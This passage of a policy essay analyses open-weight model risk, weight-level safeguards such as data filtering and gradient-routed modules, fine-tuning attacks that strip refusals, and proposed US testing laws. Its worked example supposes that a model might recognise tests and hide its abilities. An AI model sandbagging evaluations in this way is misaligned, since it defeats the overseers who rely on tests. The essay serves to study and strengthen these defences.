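Anthropic's 2023 biology study partly met this standard, because it looked for knowledge that people could not get from Google or textbooks. But Amodei described the results only in general terms, so outsiders could not check the comparison. His forecast that models would become able to help with such weapons has held up fairly well, judging by Anthropic's assessments of Claude in 2025 and 2026. Claude models are closed, however, and an open model with similar general scores may not have the same abilities in biology.

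The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct but mixed. In government tests described by TechInformed, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. On these tasks, Kimi K3 added little to what the most capable AI models could already do.

An attacker using the public versions of the American models might get much less than the 20 successes suggest, because the testers had disabled system-level safeguards that remain on in those versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If those safeguards work well, even a weaker open model could be an attacker's best option.

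The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A delay of a few months still gives software companies time to use closed models to find flaws in their software before attackers have open models of similar strength, but it helps vaccine makers much less.

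Marginal risk is a better standard than total risk for judging a single release, because withholding a model that adds no risk protects nobody. But when developers apply it to one release after another, each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so each small increase could look acceptable while the total risk became severe. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available before any open model could help with a given attack.

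### Safeguards built into the weights

The third step of Anthropic's argument would be weaker if developers could publish models that are hard to make dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo most existing protections. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get the model to reveal it.

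O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the data for one model. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the main training documents. In a milder version, for the final stage of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

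The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The method has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with this kind of retrieval. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out the missing knowledge from general science. The researchers measured danger with multiple-choice questions about harmless but related biology, and correct answers to these are a poor proxy for success in a laboratory.

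Amodei's July statement mentioned another approach as promising. Anthropic developed it with the research company AE Studio, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The method adds a small removable module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. Training on virology always updates the virology modules but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so much of the specialist knowledge collects in the modules. The developer can delete them from a public version and keep them for a trusted laboratory.

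In the most realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. One training run replaced five, and the developer could switch the four modules on or off in 16 combinations. The results held in models with up to 5 billion weights, and the separation improved as the models got larger.

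GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. The researchers measured how much of an ordinary model's training would produce equal performance on the removed subjects, so a lower figure means more thorough removal. The figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. Even 60% is far from complete removal, although some of it reflects general skill with language.

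Roland and colleagues tested resistance to attack by fine-tuning the models on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the number used in the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover some of the knowledge. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to remove cleanly.

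Cybersecurity may be an especially hard case, because finding and exploiting flaws draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers have good reason to improve. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, as Maier noted, but anyone who downloads them can try to restore that ability by fine-tuning.

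## Whether pre-release testing can decide which weights are published

Anthropic asked for compulsory testing before it published its first RSP. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted in June 2023 in response to an NTIA request, recommended making external red teaming a precondition for releasing advanced AI systems. It also proposed that researchers establish a risk threshold and that evaluations against it then become compulsory for all models. If a model fell below the threshold, its developer could go ahead under existing safety standards. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

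The company cautioned that good external red teaming had to exist before the government made it compulsory, because nearly everyone with the skills worked in private AI laboratories. It also warned that a model may still contain dangerous information even if red teamers fail to get it out.

In March 2024 Anthropic proposed testing AI models in two stages. Companies would first run a fast, automated test covering many risks, which would err on the side of flagging safe models rather than passing dangerous ones. If that test found a possible problem, human experts would examine the model more thoroughly. Anthropic expected the law to require third-party testing eventually, but wanted companies to do practice runs first.

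In 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that required developers only to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that nobody had known what form the risks would take, so stricter laws might have created pointless work and missed the main dangers. He said this had happened repeatedly with voluntary policies such as the RSP, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were left out. Laws are much harder to change than a company's own policy.

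Amodei now wanted binding tests because "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that advanced AI posed a real danger to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He compared AI models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

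Amodei justified the change by the growing danger rather than by any improvement in the tests. Lawmakers therefore still risk writing the wrong tests into law, though he can reply that waiting has become more dangerous too.

### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), alongside the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations of training) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

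Developers would run their own tests and, starting within six months of the law's enactment, regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, and would publish a review. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Ideally, Anthropic would like the government to be able to do the evaluations itself. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

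Anthropic offers options instead of a recommendation on who could block a model. An agency might act if a developer skipped a required assessment, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until the developer had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could make the agency go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own judgement of the risk.

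The framework has no specific provisions for open weights or foreign developers. An open-weight model from a large enough company would presumably fall under the same rules, but the remedies suit closed models better. Evaluators would review risk reports that developers publish every six months, but the framework does not expressly require a favourable review before each release. An agency that discovered a problem after release could cut off access to a closed model, but not to weights that people had already downloaded.

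Amodei addressed both gaps in his July statement for Anthropic. He wanted mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to test models regardless of their country of origin. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thought the party might agree, because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Without such an agreement, a US law could restrict American companies that host a Chinese model, but could not stop its developer from publishing the weights abroad.

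Congress had three major bills on frontier AI to consider in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Several options, including an agency that must go to court |
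| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

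An earlier draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, gave "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had assessed a model as a paid service could not rely on that assessment alone when it published the weights. The draft also excluded risks from already public information, but only if people could find that information somewhere other than in a general-purpose AI model. That would make it harder for a developer to excuse a release by pointing to an earlier open model, which is the main way that a focus on marginal risk can hide growth in total risk.

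### When the result is inconclusive

Amodei wrote in July that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing", but Anthropic had said in February, when it rewrote the RSP, that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give conclusive answers. Both statements can be true, because a test can provide useful evidence without settling the question. But if so, some of the most capable models will get inconclusive results, and the rule for handling those results may decide whether their developers can publish the weights.

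A developer that is unsure whether a closed model is dangerous can add safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If the model is open-weight, assuming it is dangerous until shown otherwise will often mean not publishing the weights.

Neither the framework nor the July statement includes a rule for this case. One of the framework's options would in effect favour release, because an agency could act only on listed violations. The list covers evaluations that find a significant risk and evaluators who are given too little time, but not a thorough evaluation that leaves the question open. This is an inference from the wording, and Anthropic may not have intended it. The option would reverse the rule in earlier versions of the RSP, under which doubt led to stronger protection. The SAFE AI Act could have the opposite effect, because it would require a model to meet a standard before release,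 though much would depend on how the regulator wrote that standard.

One reply is that developers can solve the problem by keeping the weights private when the evidence is unclear. This would deprive researchers and businesses of some harmless models, but the loss need not be permanent. A developer could offer the model as a service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights once better tests were available. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, which is probably too short to learn much about misuse. Anthropic has not proposed a waiting period, but one would fit its view that developers should keep control while they are unsure.

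Another reply is to rely on independent testers, who have less reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably than a company that wants to publish. But their tests can still be too weak. METR, an independent tester, could not find an upper limit to Claude Mythos 5's abilities with its existing tasks. The public also has to be able to see the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told the government's own evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing their evaluations in June 2026.

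Testers could also make their tests of open-weight models more realistic by fine-tuning the models before release. In a footnote to its 2024 post, Anthropic pointed out that a third party can fairly easily fine-tune an open model on data chosen for phishing or hacking. Testers could do the same and judge the model by what it can do afterwards. They would still have to guess what attackers might invent later, but they would not mistake a refusal that fine-tuning can remove for a lack of ability.

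### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose that developers want to release 1,000 models, and 10% of them are dangerous. A pre-release test misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones.

| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Safe | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 models that pass, 20 (about 2.7%) are dangerous. Of the 260 that the test flags, 180 (about 69%) are safe. The test is useful, since a model that passes is much less likely to be dangerous than one picked at random. But a government that blocked every flagged model would mostly block safe ones, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

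A second test would help, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's two stages. Suppose the first stage misses only 5% of dangerous models but flags half of the safe ones. The 545 flagged models then take a second test with the original error rates. The two tests together miss 24 dangerous models (5 at the first stage and 19 at the second) and block 90 safe ones. That is four more misses than with the single test, but half as many safe models blocked. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If a model recognised both as tests and hid its abilities, the second would add little.

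The cost of a miss depends on whether the developer can recall the model. Suppose that any release brings 10 units of benefit, and that a dangerous model causes 10 units of harm a month. The developer of a closed model notices after two months and stops the misuse, so the total harm is 20. Published weights stay in use for five years, so the total is 600. For a model that passed the single test, the expected harm is the chance of danger multiplied by the harm:

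- Closed model: 2.7% × 20 ≈ 0.5 units
- Open-weight model: 2.7% × 600 ≈ 16 units

With 10 units of benefit, the same test result justifies releasing the closed model but not publishing the weights. Publishing would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were below 10/600, or about 1.7%. A better test that missed only 10% of dangerous models would bring the chance down to 1.4%, so better evaluations could lead developers to publish more models, not just fewer.

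Other assumptions would change the answer. Open weights might bring more than 10 units of benefit, since more people can use and study them. If similar weights were already public, the release would add less harm. And if all the harm came from a single attack, the developer of a closed model might notice too late, so keeping control would help less.

Nobody can yet replace the invented numbers with real ones. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, testers would need to know which models are dangerous, and they are using the test to find that out.

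### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

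In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. But it called for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not follow those principles. The Associated Press covered the shutdown and Anthropic's objection in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), published by ABC News. It also reported that ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order to set up government vetting of advanced models, which was supposed to be voluntary.

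The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and again asked for legislation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI, which had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, also wanted a formal process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that government approval had become standard practice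 when the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July.

The recall worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. The government could also reverse the order, so if Anthropic was right that it was a mistake, customers lost the models for less than three weeks. A government that wrongly delays the publication of weights can also reverse its decision, but if it wrongly allows publication, it can't recall the weights.

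Anthropic also said that the standard behind the order, if applied to every company, would essentially halt new releases. This is an argument against demanding near-certainty from developers. Anthropic could still support a stricter standard for open weights, because a developer that can respond to misuse after release needs less certainty beforehand. But it would need to say how much stricter that standard should be, or competitors could fairly complain that it wants more lenient treatment for its own products than for theirs.

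### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic would benefit commercially if tests kept free competitors off the market. David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI". DMVs are the state offices that license American drivers, and the comparison suggests a slow bureaucracy that every developer has to get past. Critics of such licensing fear regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape the rules to their advantage. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in July 2026, warned that capture could leave only a few models able to pass government review.

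Anthropic had raised the same problem in 2024, when it said it was "not an impartial actor" on open models. It also warned that an accurate test that was hard to run would favour richer companies, and that industry groups tend to support rules with high compliance costs. It proposed a small number of narrow tests run by trusted outsiders. Critics can use these admissions to judge whether its current proposals are fair.

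The framework's size thresholds would exempt most start-ups and universities, which largely addresses the complaint about costs for small developers. A large developer that gives its weights away would still bear the same testing costs as Anthropic, with less revenue from the model. The July draft of the FRONTIER Act was more lenient, requiring licensed verifiers to assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

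Each exemption also leaves a gap, because a company below the threshold could publish a dangerous model without any compulsory test. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. But regulators would then have to test small developers' models to find out which ones exceeded the threshold. The cheap automated stage that Anthropic proposed in 2024 might make this affordable, if it rarely missed a dangerous model.

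### Critics who want more than testing

Other critics think release tests are too weak, and some doubt they will be ready in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal regime, objected that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors did not yet exist and would take years to develop. It also warned that Congress might override state AI laws before a federal replacement was ready. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this problem because it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals. But the White House's AI task force has already given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

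A deeper objection is that a test at release comes too late, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally without publishing it, and somebody can steal the weights. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require tests before internal use as well. It would also let the government require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider this power the bill's most important feature, because it could in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

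Amodei also accepts that testing may not be enough. In his June essay, he wrote that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. If governments limited capability, regulators would not have to prove that a particular finished model was dangerous, but they would still have to measure how capable models were becoming. Companies do not yet agree on how to do that, as Kaplan's objections to using loss show.
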